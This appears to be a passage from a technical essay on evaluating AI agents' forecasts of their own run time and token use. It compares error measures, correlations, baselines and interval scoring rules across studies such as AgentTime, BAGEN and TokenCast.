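| GPT-5, time | 6.11 | 5.11 | 1.81 |
| Tokens, 6.11 times too low | 0.16 | 0.84 | 1.81 |
| Tokens, 20 times too low | 0.05 | 0.95 | 3.00 |
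| GPT-4o, time | 3.60 | 2.60 | 1.28 |
| OLMo3-7B, time | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-8B, time | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The first two predictions are wrong by the same factor, but the MRE of the time estimate is six times as large. Even the token prediction that is 20 times too low has a much smaller MRE than GPT-5's or GPT-4o's time estimate.

These are the MREs of single, typical estimates. The published means also set a lower limit on the MMRE. The average distance of x / y from 1 can't be smaller than the distance of its average from 1, so GPT-5's MMRE is at least 6.03 and GPT-4o's is at least 3.41. Any token predictor whose estimates were all too low would have a lower MMRE than either model, however inaccurate they were.

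Qwen3-8B would also score worse than it. Its median estimate was only 22% too low, but its MMRE is at least 1.66 because a few of its estimates were far too high.

A calculation based on Sol's results in AgentTime shows the same problem for a whole set of predictions. If Sol's log-ratio errors follow a bell curve, its bias (a factor of 3) and typical miss (a factor of 3.8) imply an MMRE of about 5.3. A token predictor with exactly the same errors in the opposite direction would also miss by a typical factor of 3.8, but its MMRE would be about 0.79.

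A researcher who saw only 5.3 and 0.79 would probably conclude that agents understand their token use much better than their speed. Dividing by the estimate (MER) would swap the two scores and suggest the opposite. The log-ratio error would be the same for both, which is correct because the two predictors' errors differ only in direction.

We do not yet know which kind of prediction is worse. Bai and colleagues have published their data, so calculating the geometric mean of the ratio of predicted to actual tokens for each model would be a good first step.

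### Why time is too high and tokens are too low

Garikaparthi's explanation for the high time estimates is that models learn from text, which contains a great deal about how long tasks take people, but have no direct information about the speed of the hardware they run on. In the experiments, estimates were too high for two models and poorly related to actual times for the other two. Garikaparthi didn't examine or change what the models had learned from, so it is a conjecture that the estimates come from human durations.

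Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long tasks would take them and how long the same tasks would take a skilled professional. Agents that simply repeated human durations would give the same answer to both questions. Fable 5 and Sol roughly did so on short tasks, but on long tasks they expected to be about ten times faster than a person. For rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the programming language Lua, Fable 5 estimated 8 hours for itself and 4,000 hours for a human. The agents may therefore be repeating human durations on short tasks, but on long ones they make a large allowance for their own speed.

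Wherever its estimates come from, an agent that doesn't know its own speed will overestimate its time on a fast system and underestimate it on a slow one. This fits several results. GPT-5's overestimates shrank when more reasoning made it slower, and two agents with similar estimates on ProgramBench had very different errors because one took five times as long. Faster hardware could therefore make an agent's time estimates worse even if the model stays the same.

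Agents are much better at judging time when they can see evidence of it. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long a finished run had taken, and Sol's answers were off by a typical factor of 1.07. When the researchers removed timestamps and other clues from the record, the factor rose to 5.4, which supports the view that agents have no internal clock. The researchers suggest that agents may base their forecasts on typical durations learned from timestamps in their training data, or on assumptions about how fast they generate text. They say their experiments can't distinguish these explanations.

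Agents may underestimate their token use because their predictions leave out the history that they send back to the model at every step. This history accounted for most of the tokens in the study by Bai and colleagues. This is only a conjecture, but it would explain why the predictions for input tokens were especially low.

But it can't be the whole explanation, because the predictions for output were also too low, and an agent doesn't generate its earlier output again at every step. Lin and colleagues, who counted only fresh tokens, also found mostly underestimates. Agents probably also underestimate how much work they will do. In the study by Bai and colleagues, agents in the expensive runs often viewed and edited the same files again, which an agent that plans for a smooth run would leave out of its prediction. Similarly, Garikaparthi found that Qwen3-8B produced three to five times as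 many tokens when it reasoned before answering, but its time estimates did not rise to match.

An agent can underestimate how many model calls a task will need and still overestimate how long it will take. Suppose it expects to make 20 calls at three minutes each but makes 40 at 15 seconds each. It predicts an hour and takes ten minutes, so its time estimate is six times too high. With the growing history from the earlier example (10,000 tokens at first and 2,000 more per call), the model reads 580,000 input tokens over 20 calls and 1.96 million over 40. The agent's token estimate is then 3.4 times too low even if it allows for the repeated input. If it counts each piece of text only once, it predicts 48,000 tokens, which is about 41 times too low.

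This account fits the results, but the studies also differed in their models, tasks and prompts. For example, the agents that predicted tokens could inspect the code first, while those in the main time experiment received only a question about the task. That difference probably isn't the cause, since letting Sol try out the program made its time estimates longer. A direct test would have one agent predict its calls, tokens and minutes for the same tasks, but none of the three studies did this.

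## Correlation, baselines and averages over tasks

Researchers often use correlation to compare predictions in minutes with predictions in tokens, because correlation has no units. The usual version, the Pearson correlation, is the covariance of the estimates and the actual values divided by the product of their standard deviations. It ranges from −1 to 1, and it equals 1 when the points on a plot of estimates against actual values lie on a rising straight line.

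The correlation is 1 whenever the estimates and the actual times lie on a rising straight line, so a high correlation doesn't mean that the estimates are right. Multiplying every estimate by ten leaves the correlation unchanged, because the covariance and the standard deviation of the estimates both grow tenfold. Alice's estimates are all three times too high, but their correlation with the actual times is 1. Bob always answers 20 minutes. His correlation is undefined because the formula divides by the standard deviation of his estimates, which is zero.

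Garikaparthi's results show that a higher correlation doesn't imply less bias. GPT-5 had the highest correlation of the four models, though its estimates were typically six times too high. Qwen3-8B's typical estimate was much closer to the actual value, but its correlation was only 0.18, too weak to distinguish from zero.

### Raw values, logarithms and ranks

A correlation also depends on the scale. Suppose five tasks take 2, 4, 8, 16 and 600 minutes, and a forecaster estimates 16, 8, 4, 2 and 600. The forecaster has recognised the one very long task but ranked the other four in reverse order.

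| Correlation | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson, raw values | minutes | 0.999 |
| Pearson, logarithms | factors | 0.76 |
| Spearman | ranks | 0 |
| Kendall | the order of each pair of tasks | −0.2 |

The long task almost entirely determines a correlation computed on raw values. Taking logarithms reduces its influence, and a rank correlation does not depend on how much longer it is than the others. The correlation of logarithms is usually the best choice for durations and token counts, which often range over several orders of magnitude. A rank correlation is better if the estimates will only be used to decide which task to run first.

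All of these correlations also depend on how varied the tasks are. Suppose a forecaster always reports the true median of each task, and individual runs vary around that median with a log-sd of 0.5. If the medians themselves have a log-sd of 1.5, the correlation of logarithms is 0.95, but it falls to 0.51 if their log-sd is only 0.3. The highest correlation that Bai and colleagues found, 0.39, came from bugs in a single collection, so it is not directly comparable with a correlation from a mixture of exam questions and research projects.

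### The slope, and a lucky flat guess

The log-log slope, which shows how much estimates rise with the actual times, is b in the fitted line

ln x = a + b · ln y

Guessing the same duration for every task gives a slope of 0. Like correlation, the slope ignores constant bias. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko point out that estimates that are always double the actual time have a slope of 1, as exact estimates do, so they report the slope with the bias and the typical error.

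In the first experiment, in which agents rebuilt programs, Claude Opus 4.8 looked well calibrated mostly because its runs happened to take about as long as it usually guessed. Its slope was only 0.24, which means that a program that takes ten times as long gets an estimate only 1.7 times as long. GPT-5.5 made similar guesses but finished much sooner.

If the two agents had swapped speeds, Opus 4.8's average estimate would have been 5.7 times too high and GPT-5.5's only 15% too low, although what each knew about the programs would not have changed. Even Opus 4.8's record of 64% of estimates within a factor of 1.5 is not very impressive, because a constant guess of 90 minutes is that close to every run that takes between 60 and 135 minutes.

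A high slope can also mislead if it pools different kinds of task. In another experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work on each task for three different lengths of time, and requested longer times for harder tasks. The slope of Fable 5.1's working time on the requested time was 0.59 over all runs but only 0.24 among runs of the same task, because much of the apparent response came from harder tasks taking longer anyway.

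The same could be true of the slopes of 0.89 to 1.12 for agents' forecasts on the 222 AgentTime tasks, which came from 18 benchmarks. An agent could have a slope close to 1 if it only recognised the type of task and predicted the usual duration for that type. Calculating the slope within each benchmark would show whether the agents can do more than that.

### Why good estimates are often compressed

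Random variation between runs lowers even a perfect forecaster's slope to slightly below 1. A forecaster who is also unsure about the task itself should have a lower slope still. Suppose task durations vary around 60 minutes with a log-sd of 1, and an agent's first impressions of them are also off by a log-sd of 1. If its impression of a task is 240 minutes, it is more likely to have overestimated the duration than underestimated it. The best estimate is halfway between 60 and 240 on the logarithmic scale, which is 120 minutes. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage.

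| | Slope of ln x on ln y | Slope of ln y on ln x | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First impressions | 1 | 0.5 | factor of 2.7 |
| Shrunk estimates | 0.5 | 1 | factor of 2.0 |

The first impressions have a slope of 1 but larger errors, so an evaluator who picked the forecaster with the slope closest to 1 would choose the worse one. Fitting the line with the actual values as the outcome avoids this mistake. A slope of 1 then means that when one estimate is double another, the actual time is typically double too. Economists call this check a Mincer–Zarnowitz regression.

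Opus 4.8's slope of 0.24 is therefore not necessarily a mistake. With the right amount of shrinkage, the slope equals the square of the correlation of logarithms, so 0.24 would be ideal if that correlation were about 0.49. If the correlation is higher, Opus 4.8 shrank its estimates too much, and if it is lower, too little. Either way, estimates that vary so little don't much help someone decide which program to rebuild first.

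### Skill against a baseline

A direct way to find out whether a forecaster knows more than the usual duration is to compare its error with that of a simple baseline:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's error / baseline's error)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, one that only matches the baseline has 0, and one that does worse has a negative skill. Hewamalage and colleagues explain why the comparison with a baseline matters using a series that moves at random, as stock prices nearly do. The best possible forecast for such a series is the last known value, so a complex method that seems to beat it has only been lucky. They add that readers can't tell whether a forecast with a MAPE of 1% is good unless they know what a simple method would have scored.

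*Evaluating Prediction Systems in Software Project Estimation* (Shepperd and MacDonell, 2012) proposed a version of skill called standardised accuracy (SA). The baseline is random guessing, which uses the actual effort of another project, picked at random, as the prediction for each project. Researchers repeat this about 1,000 times and average the absolute errors. SA is the percentage by which a prediction method's mean absolute error is lower than that average. The spread of errors across the runs shows how well guessing can do by luck, and Shepperd and MacDonell want a method to beat at least 95% of the runs.

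They applied SA to three published studies that Shepperd had co-authored, and in their view none of the original conclusions held up. One study had compared two methods on 16 telecoms projects and found that the newer one was better. The newer method's SA was −3% and the older one's was −17%, so both were worse than guessing.

The second study had used 18 projects to compare regression with estimation by analogy, which copies the effort of similar past projects. Analogy had a much better MMRE (39% against 86%). But regression had a slightly better SA (54% against 50%), and the two methods' absolute errors did not differ significantly. Analogy estimated only 123 units of effort for one project that took 992. That miss works out to over a third of analogy's total absolute error but only about an eighth of its total relative error.

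In the third study, on 77 projects, two refinements raised the SA of analogy from 45% to 57% and 68%. Both gains were statistically significant, but Shepperd and MacDonell judged the first too small to matter and the second marginal, based on effect size (the reduction in average error divided by the standard deviation of the errors). That seems too harsh, because errors on skewed data have a very large standard deviation, which makes almost any improvement look small. The refinements cut the average error by 21% and 41%, and a company might be glad of the larger cut.

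Random guessing is also a very weak baseline. If task durations are lognormal with a median of 60 minutes and σ = 1, random guessing misses by 103 minutes on average, while always guessing 60 minutes misses by 68. That constant guess has an SA of 34%, even though it gives every task the same estimate. Always guessing the mean misses by 76 minutes, which is also much better than random guessing, although Shepperd and MacDonell write that random guessing converges on using the mean. A negative SA is therefore a very bad result, but a positive one doesn't show that a forecaster can tell long tasks from short ones.

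### Baselines that are hard to beat

The median of past tasks is a better baseline, and it is easy to compute if records exist. Ouyang and colleagues used one when they tested TokenCast, comparing each method's error with that of a predictor that always gives the median for the same model, set of tasks and stage of the run. For two models on two sets of tasks, averaged over four stages, the agents' self-predictions had only 6% to 18% less error than this baseline, while TokenCast had 25% to 41% less.

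Transcript length is a strong baseline for estimates of a run's duration made after it ends. In a preliminary study of 200 runs in Claude Code and 200 in Codex, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long the run had taken, then compared the answers with a count of visible events, such as messages and commands. On a logarithmic scale, the count correlated with the actual time at 0.91 in Claude Code, compared with 0.86 for the agents' answers. In Codex, the correlations were 0.52 for the count and 0.48 for the answers.

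An agent could therefore seem to have a sense of time when it is only judging how much text it can see. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko caution that these correlations don't establish whether the agents' answers contain any information beyond the event count. An evaluator could test this by predicting the actual time from the count alone, then checking whether adding the agent's answer improves the prediction. Comparing the count and the answers on accuracy as well as correlation also requires a conversion rate in minutes per event.

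Evaluators should average the agent's errors and the baseline's errors separately over all tasks, then divide the first average by the second. Suppose the baseline predicts 30 minutes for a task, the agent predicts 41 and the task takes 31. The agent's error is 10 minutes and the baseline's is 1, so the ratio is ten, only because the baseline happened to be almost exactly right. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that a few such tasks can dominate an average of ratios.

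### How averaging picks the winner

Skill depends on how the errors are averaged, which can change which forecaster scores better. Suppose three tasks take 2, 30 and 600 minutes. Carol estimates 20, 60 and 540 minutes, and Dan estimates 3, 40 and 400. Carol is only 10% too low on the long task but too high by factors of 10 and 2 on the others, while Dan is off by a factor of 1.3 to 1.5 every time.

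| Measure | Carol | Dan | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 36 min | 70 min | Carol |
| WAPE, all tasks together | 17% | 33% | Carol |
| WAPE, average of short and long tasks | 80% | 34% | Dan |
| Mean log-ratio error, as a factor | 2.8 | 1.4 | Dan |

WAPE is the weighted absolute percentage error, the total of the misses divided by the total of the actual values:

WAPE = Σ|y − x| / Σy

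WAPE equals the average of the tasks' MREs, weighted by actual duration. The weights cancel the division by actual duration that makes MMRE favour low estimates, so the best estimate under WAPE is the median, as it is for absolute error.

On a single set of tasks, WAPE is the mean absolute error divided by the mean actual value, so the same predictor always scores best on both. WAPE is useful for comparing errors across different sets. Ouyang and colleagues used it to compare their errors on long documents with those on exam questions, because the average run used 771,000 tokens for the documents and 51,000 for the questions.

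Calculating WAPE for each group of tasks and then averaging the results can change which predictor scores best. In the third row of the table, the 2-minute and 30-minute tasks form one group and the 600-minute task forms the other. Carol's WAPE is 150% on the short tasks and 10% on the long one, so her average is 80%. A paper that reports "average WAPE" should therefore explain which tasks it grouped together.

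The right average depends on what the estimates are for. Carol's estimates add up to 620 minutes, close to the actual total of 632, while Dan's total is 30% too low, so Carol's are more useful for buying computing time for all three tasks. Since most of these tasks are short, Dan's estimates are more useful for deciding whether to wait for the next answer or go to lunch. Log-ratio error also better shows how well a forecaster understands tasks of different lengths.

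Ratios of a forecaster's error to a baseline's error should be averaged with a geometric mean, just as ratios of estimate to actual should. If a forecaster has half the baseline's error on one set of tasks and double on another, the arithmetic mean of the two ratios is 1.25, which wrongly favours the baseline, while the geometric mean is 1.

However, the geometric mean is a bad choice for errors in minutes. Hewamalage and colleagues note that a method can be perfect on one item, do badly on all the others and still rank best, because a single error of zero makes the product zero. Error factors don't have this problem, because a perfect estimate has a factor of 1.

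### Small samples and repeated runs

Even with a suitable measure and average, the better forecaster can score worse by chance. Myrtveit and colleagues simulated 1,000 samples of 40 software projects each, drawn from the same population, and compared regression with estimation by analogy on each sample. The regression had the same form as the equation that generated the data, so it should have scored better.

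| Measure | Samples in which regression won |
|---|---|
| MMRE | 0.6% |
| Mean absolute error | 84.6% |
| Balanced relative error | 91.9% |
| Mean MER | 97.2% |

The choice between MMRE and mean MER almost completely reversed the result, partly because Myrtveit and colleagues tuned the analogy method to each measure in turn but always fitted the regression by least squares. This gave analogy an advantage that was decisive under MMRE. Hewamalage and colleagues describe the same unfairness in machine learning, where some papers compare methods by absolute error after training only their own method to minimise it.

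The result for absolute error is more worrying because the measure has no obvious flaw. A researcher using it on one sample of 40 projects would still have picked the wrong model about 15% of the time.

Myrtveit and colleagues doubted that larger samples would make the results consistent. They are probably right about MMRE, but a larger sample should help with absolute error. If the average difference between the two models stayed the same, four times as many projects would raise regression's share of wins from about 85% to 98%. The difference might shrink, though, because analogy also improves with more past projects to draw on.

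Studies of agents have similar limits. In Garikaparthi's study of 68 tasks, GPT-5's correlation of 0.55 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.36 to 0.70, using a standard approximation. The interval for GPT-4o's correlation of 0.35 is about 0.12 to 0.54, so the two overlap considerably. Even with the 222 tasks in Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's study, the interval for GPT-6 Astra's slope of 1.12 is 0.97 to 1.29, which includes 1.

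A typical bias is easier to estimate. The log-ratio errors of GPT-5.6 Sol have a standard deviation of about 1.2, so with 222 tasks, the uncertainty range for its threefold overestimate is about 2.6 to 3.5 times. With only 20 tasks, the range would be about 1.8 to 5 times. Both ranges assume that the tasks are independent, but tasks from the same benchmark probably aren't, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

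Adding tasks narrows these ranges more efficiently than repeating each task. Suppose an agent's log-ratio errors have a standard deviation of 1.15 between tasks and 0.35 between runs of the same task. With 220 runs, an evaluator would know the average bias about twice as precisely from 220 tasks run once as from 55 tasks run four times. Treating the four runs of each task as independent results would make the confidence interval only about half as wide as it should be. Ouyang and colleagues avoid a related problem by giving each task equal weight, however many times they ran it.

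Repeated runs of each task are needed to measure how much of the error no forecaster could have avoided. With only one run per task, an estimate that is off by a factor of two could mean that the forecaster misjudged the task or that the run was unusually slow.

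## Scoring intervals and distributions

A forecaster can say in advance how large an error to expect, but a single-number estimate doesn't include that information. Suppose two agents each estimate 60 minutes, one for a routine job and the other for an unfamiliar one, and both estimates are the true median. If the routine job has a log-sd of 0.27, like the prostate operation, 90% of runs take between 38 and 94 minutes. If the unfamiliar job has a log-sd of 1, like the 60-minute task, 90% take between 12 minutes and more than five hours. Anyone reserving a machine would plan very differently for the two jobs.

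Forecasters can express this uncertainty as an interval ("12 to 311 minutes, with 90% confidence"), as several percentiles, or as a full distribution. Each format needs its own measure of error.

### Proper scoring rules

A proper scoring rule is a score for a stated distribution that is best, on average, when forecasters state what they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) uses the convention that lower scores are better. If S(F, y) is the penalty for stating the distribution F when the actual value is y, the rule is proper if

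E[S(F, y)] ≤ E[S(G, y)] whenever y really follows F

for every other distribution G. It is strictly proper if no other distribution can tie. This extends the idea of consistency from point estimates to whole distributions.

Some sensible-looking scores fail this test badly. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) examined 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast came from five runs of a weather model, and the actual errors were about 1.55 times as large as the spread of the runs implied. Gneiting and Raftery multiplied the spread by various factors and checked which factor scored best. Under four proper scores, the best factors were between 1.6 and 2.4, so forecasts scored better when they expressed more uncertainty. The best factor was 0.05 under one improper score, the forecast's probability density at the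 actual value, and 0.02 under another, the probability it gave to within one millibar of that value. A forecaster trying to maximise either improper score would have claimed near-certainty, although the original forecasts were already overconfident.

### Percentiles and intervals

Quantile loss, also called pinball loss, scores a single percentile. For a stated quantile q at level τ (0.9 for the 90th percentile), the loss is

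- 2τ · (y − q) if the run takes longer than q
- 2(1 − τ) · (q − y) if it takes less time

Up to a constant factor, this is the rule that priced overruns and idle time for the reserved machine. The factor of 2 makes the loss at the median equal to the absolute error. The 90th percentile for the 60-minute task is 216 minutes. If a run takes 100 minutes, the loss for that answer is 0.2 × 116, or about 23. If the run takes 300 minutes, the loss is 1.8 × 84, or about 151.

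Coverage is the share of actual values that fall inside the predicted intervals, and it is easy to game. Someone who always answers "between one minute and one week" will cover almost everything. Requiring exactly 90% coverage doesn't prevent this, because a forecaster could answer "between zero and a century" nine times out of ten and "exactly zero" the tenth time.

Intervals with the right coverage can still be nearly useless. Suppose the true medians of a set of tasks have a log-sd of 1.5, and runs of each task vary around its median with a log-sd of 0.5. Someone who knows only the overall distribution can cover 90% of runs by giving the same interval every time, but its upper end has to be about 180 times its lower end. Someone who knows each task's median can get the same coverage with a ratio of about 5.

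The interval score combines width and coverage. For an interval from l to u that should contain the actual value with probability 1 − α, it is

(u − l) + (2/α) · (distance by which y falls outside the interval)

For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each minute by which the actual duration falls outside the interval adds as much to the score as 20 minutes of extra width. The table gives calculated averages over very many runs of the 60-minute task.

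| Interval, in minutes | Coverage | Width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10,080 (one week) | about 100% | 10,079 | 10,079 |
| 12 to 311 (5th to 95th percentile) | 90% | 299 | 505 |
| 2 to 217 (shortest with 90% coverage) | 90% | 215 | 551 |
| 30 to 120 | 51% | 90 | 789 |

*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) explains that the interval score is the sum of the quantile losses at the interval's two ends, divided by α. The score therefore rewards reporting the 5th and 95th percentiles, even though a shorter interval has the same coverage.

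Gneiting and Raftery compared three methods for making 95% intervals in a simulation of 100,000 forecasts. All three had coverage within 0.1 percentage points of the target. The method with the smallest average width had a worse interval score than the correct percentiles (10.64 against 9.55), even though its intervals were narrower (3.79 against 4.00). Its average width was smaller because its intervals had almost no width when uncertainty was highest.

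*Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) proves that no score can reliably reward forecasters for giving the shortest interval with 90% coverage, over practically relevant classes of distributions. Suitable scores do exist for the interval between two fixed percentiles. The interval score is essentially the only one that treats misses on both sides alike and doesn't change when the same constant is added to the outcome and both ends of the interval. Evaluators should therefore ask for fixed percentiles rather than the shortest interval.

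### Whole distributions

The logarithmic score is −ln p(y), where p(y) is the probability (or density) that the forecast gave to what actually happened. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the forecast's cumulative distribution F with the actual value at every possible duration t:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here 1{y ≤ t} is 1 if the run has finished by time t and 0 otherwise, and X and X′ are two independent draws from the forecast. The first term on the right is the average absolute error of a random draw. The second term rewards spread, and without it forecasters would score best by giving a single number.

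Suppose again that a task is equally likely to take 10, 20 or 90 minutes. Erin gives each duration a probability of one third. Frank gives 98% to 20 minutes and 1% to each of the others. If the task takes 20 minutes, Erin's average miss is (10 + 0 + 70)/3, or 26.7 minutes. Two draws from her forecast differ by 35.6 minutes on average. Her CRPS is her average miss minus half that difference, or 26.7 − 17.8 = 8.9 minutes.

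| Actual time | Log score: Erin | Log score: Frank | CRPS: Erin | CRPS: Frank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.10 | 4.61 | 12.2 | 9.8 |
| 20 minutes | 1.10 | 0.02 | 8.9 | 0.0 |
| 90 minutes | 1.10 | 4.61 | 32.2 | 68.6 |
| Average | 1.10 | 3.08 | 17.8 | 26.1 |

Erin's forecast is correct, so she must do better on average under both scores. Frank's log score is equally bad whether a run takes 10 minutes or 90, because it depends only on the probability he gave to the actual value. But his CRPS is much better for the 10-minute run, because he put most of his probability only ten minutes away. If Frank had given 90 minutes zero probability, a single 90-minute run would have made his log score infinite.

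The CRPS is usually the better choice for durations, where a forecast should get some credit for being close. It is measured in minutes, and for a forecaster who gives only one number it equals the absolute error, so an evaluator can compare single estimates directly with distributions. Someone who always answers "20 minutes" has an average error of 26.7 minutes here, compared with 17.8 for Erin.

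The log score also has a weakness when actual values are rounded. Gneiting and Raftery describe a 2005 forecasting challenge in which it encouraged forecasters to put artificially high densities on the exact values that could occur. If a timer records whole minutes, a forecaster could put high densities at exactly 14, 15 and 16 minutes and get a better score without knowing anything about the task. Asking for the probability of each minute instead of a density removes the problem.

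An agent is unlikely to write out a full distribution, but it can state several percentiles. The CRPS is the average of the quantile loss over all levels from 0 to 1, so averaging the loss over many evenly spaced percentiles approximates the CRPS. Epidemic forecasters use this approximation and call it the weighted interval score.

### Scoring on a logarithmic scale

When the interval score and the CRPS are computed in minutes, long tasks dominate their averages, as they do with absolute error. A perfect forecast of the 60-minute task has an average CRPS of about 51 minutes, and a perfect forecast of a task with the same σ and ten times the median averages about 515 minutes. Taking logarithms of the forecast and the actual value before scoring makes both averages 0.56.

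Scoring on the log scale also changes how misses above and below the interval compare. For a 90% interval from 12 to 311 minutes, the interval score in minutes is about 6,500 if a run takes twice the upper end and 415 if it takes half the lower end. On the log scale, both runs score 17.2. The best 90% interval stays the same, because taking logarithms doesn't change which value is the 5th or 95th percentile.

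Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) argued for computing the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) on logarithms in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, using forecasts of COVID-19. Epidemics grow multiplicatively, and case numbers vary enormously between countries, as token counts do between tasks. The CRPS of logarithms is a version of relative error for distributions, and for a single estimate it equals the absolute value of the log-ratio error.

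Bosse and colleagues rescored weekly forecasts, each consisting of 23 percentiles, that seven models made for 32 European locations between March 2021 and December 2022. In raw counts, scores depended mostly on the size of the outbreak, and models were penalized heavily for missing the downturn after a peak. On the log scale, scores were more even across locations, and the penalty was larger for failing to predict an upswing while numbers were still low. The models' rankings on any single forecast hardly changed between the two scales, but their rankings by average score changed considerably. The combined forecast of all the models ranked first on both scales.

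Neither scale is right for every purpose. Missing an epidemic's peak by 50,000 cases matters to hospitals, and Bosse and colleagues recommend using log-scale scores alongside the usual ones.

A proper score stays proper if the logarithms of the forecast and the actual value are scored, but not if the logarithm is taken after scoring. When Bosse and colleagues took the logarithm of the scores on simulated data, overconfident models did best. They also warn against dividing a score by the actual value, which the forecaster doesn't yet know, because this can make the score improper. Dividing a forecaster's average score by a baseline's average is technically improper too, but the practice is well established and most forecasters consider it harmless.

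If an agent predicts "0 to 20 minutes", the interval is infinitely wide on the log scale, so an evaluator should set a minimum duration, such as one second, before taking logarithms.

### BAGEN: how much budget is left?

BAGEN is the most detailed test so far of whether agents can give intervals for their own remaining effort. Lin and colleagues tested five models (GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B) in four environments: Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets; Search-R1, where agents answer questions by searching; SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs; and Warehouse, a simulated business with budgets for money, time and storage.

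Each model worked through the tasks while the researchers recorded the resources each turn used. They then replayed each record to the same model, stopping after each turn to ask for lower and upper limits on the resources it still needed. The model could also declare the task impossible. Because the questions came after the run, answering them could not add to the run's resource use.

In one example, an agent has to find out which college the author of *The Hobbit* attended. After its first search it predicts that it needs another 450 to 700 tokens, and it actually needs 570. After the second search it predicts 120 to 250 and needs 180. Both intervals are hits, which was unusual in the experiments themselves:

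| Environment | Lowest share of hits | Highest share of hits |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 6.5% (Qwen3) | 44.3% (GPT-5.2) |
| Search-R1 | 0% (Qwen3) | 36.5% (Sonnet 4.6) |
| Sokoban | 8.8% (Gemini 3.1) | 46.4% (Opus 4.7) |
| Warehouse | 17.3% (Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3) | 50.2% (Gemini 3.1) |

A different model came first in each environment, and the most successful agent was often not the best at predicting. Opus 4.7 answered the most search questions correctly (76%), but only 23% of its search intervals were hits, compared with 36.5% of Sonnet's. This comparison is weak because Opus's search runs averaged 1.8 turns, so 128 runs gave only about 100 predictions, and the hit rate counts only those from successful runs.

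Models tended to underestimate in all 20 pairings of model and environment, and this tendency lasted throughout the run. It was strongest in Gemini and Qwen3. Overestimates became more common late in a run but remained less common than underestimates.

The predictions did contain some information. In Warehouse, Lin and colleagues compared the midpoint of each interval with a baseline that assumes resource use will continue at its average rate so far. The agents' midpoints were usually more accurate than the baseline for storage, especially early on, but for money the baseline was often just as accurate.

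### The interval that BAGEN's score rewards

Lin and colleagues scored each interval by multiplying coverage by tightness:

score = (1 if the interval contains y, otherwise 0) × max(0, 1 − (u − l)/y)

Here a higher score is better. The agent's first interval in the *Hobbit* example is 250 tokens wide and the actual value is 570, so it scores 1 − 250/570, or 0.56. The second interval scores 0.28.

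The formula has no target coverage, so the best interval depends on how the score weighs an interval's width against whether it contains the actual duration. The table shows the best intervals for tasks whose durations are lognormally distributed with a median of 60 minutes.

| Log-sd (σ) | 5th to 95th percentile | Interval with the best average score | Coverage of that interval |
|---|---|---|---|
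| 0.1 | 51 to 71 minutes | 51 to 69 minutes | 87% |
| 0.5 | 26 to 137 minutes | 46 to 74 minutes | 36% |
| 1 | 12 to 311 minutes | 45 to 73 minutes | 19% |

For a very predictable task, the interval with the best average score is close to an ordinary 90% interval. As uncertainty grows, the best interval soon stops widening, and its upper end is never more than about 1.6 times its lower end. This is because an interval scores zero when it is wider than the actual value. The honest 90% interval for the 60-minute task is 299 minutes wide, so it can score above zero only on runs of between 299 and 311 minutes, and its average score is practically zero. The interval from 45 to 73 minutes averages about 0.10, although it misses four times out of five.

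The score can't be blamed for the five models' low coverage, because the prompts didn't mention the score. They asked for an interval "as tight as possible while still covering" the true value, without giving a confidence level. This is close to asking for the shortest interval, which no score can reliably reward, and it leaves no exact target to compare the results with. Still, "while still covering" suggests that most intervals should contain the true value, and at best about half did. The score can't explain the direction of the misses either, because under the best intervals in the table, only 52% to 55% of the misses would be too low.

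The score matters much more for the results after training. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on easier Sokoban puzzles. They first fine-tuned it on example intervals centred on the true number of remaining tokens, then used reinforcement learning. The reward was 1.8 times the interval's tightness for a hit, plus a fixed 0.2 for correctly declaring a puzzle impossible. Coverage rose from 10.5% to 47%, which the paper's summary describes as a cap. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning is the bottleneck.

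| Training | Coverage | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 0.021 |
| Examples with intervals of ±1,000 tokens | 96.8% | 0.073 |
| Examples with ±30%, then reinforcement learning | 46.8% | 0.264 |
| Examples with ±10%, then reinforcement learning | 27.9% | 0.289 |

The same model reached 97% coverage when its examples had wide intervals, so 47% is not a limit. Those intervals were too wide to be of much use, but even between the other two runs, the one with 28% coverage got a higher reward than the one with 47%. By calculation, essentially all of the 97% run's reward of 0.073 came from puzzles it correctly declared impossible, and none came from its intervals. In another run, which started from examples of ±100 tokens, reinforcement learning raised the reward from 0.095 to 0.126 while coverage fell from 53% to 13%.

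Reward and coverage can also rise together. In the run that reached 47% coverage, reinforcement learning raised coverage from 37% and cut the typical error of the interval's midpoint from 54% to 28%. The model had become better at predicting, which would have improved any reasonable score. With the same method, coverage reached 57% on search questions and 79% for Warehouse costs. These results show that training can improve the predictions, but they don't show how well calibrated a model could become if it were rewarded for calibration.

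### TokenCast and an explicit 90% target

Ouyang and colleagues avoided this ambiguity when they tested TokenCast, their forecaster trained on records of earlier runs. They asked the agents for the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of their token use, and used the interval score to evaluate the outer two as a 90% interval.

To produce its own intervals, TokenCast first uses separate models to predict the 5th and 95th percentiles. It then measures how far actual values fall outside these intervals on tasks it hasn't trained on, and widens both ends by an amount based on those misses. The comparison used tasks that the agents had run many times.

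| What the forecast covers | TokenCast: coverage | TokenCast: interval score | Self-prediction: coverage | Self-prediction: interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task, before the start | 82.0% | 1,548,000 | 52.7% | 3,335,000 |
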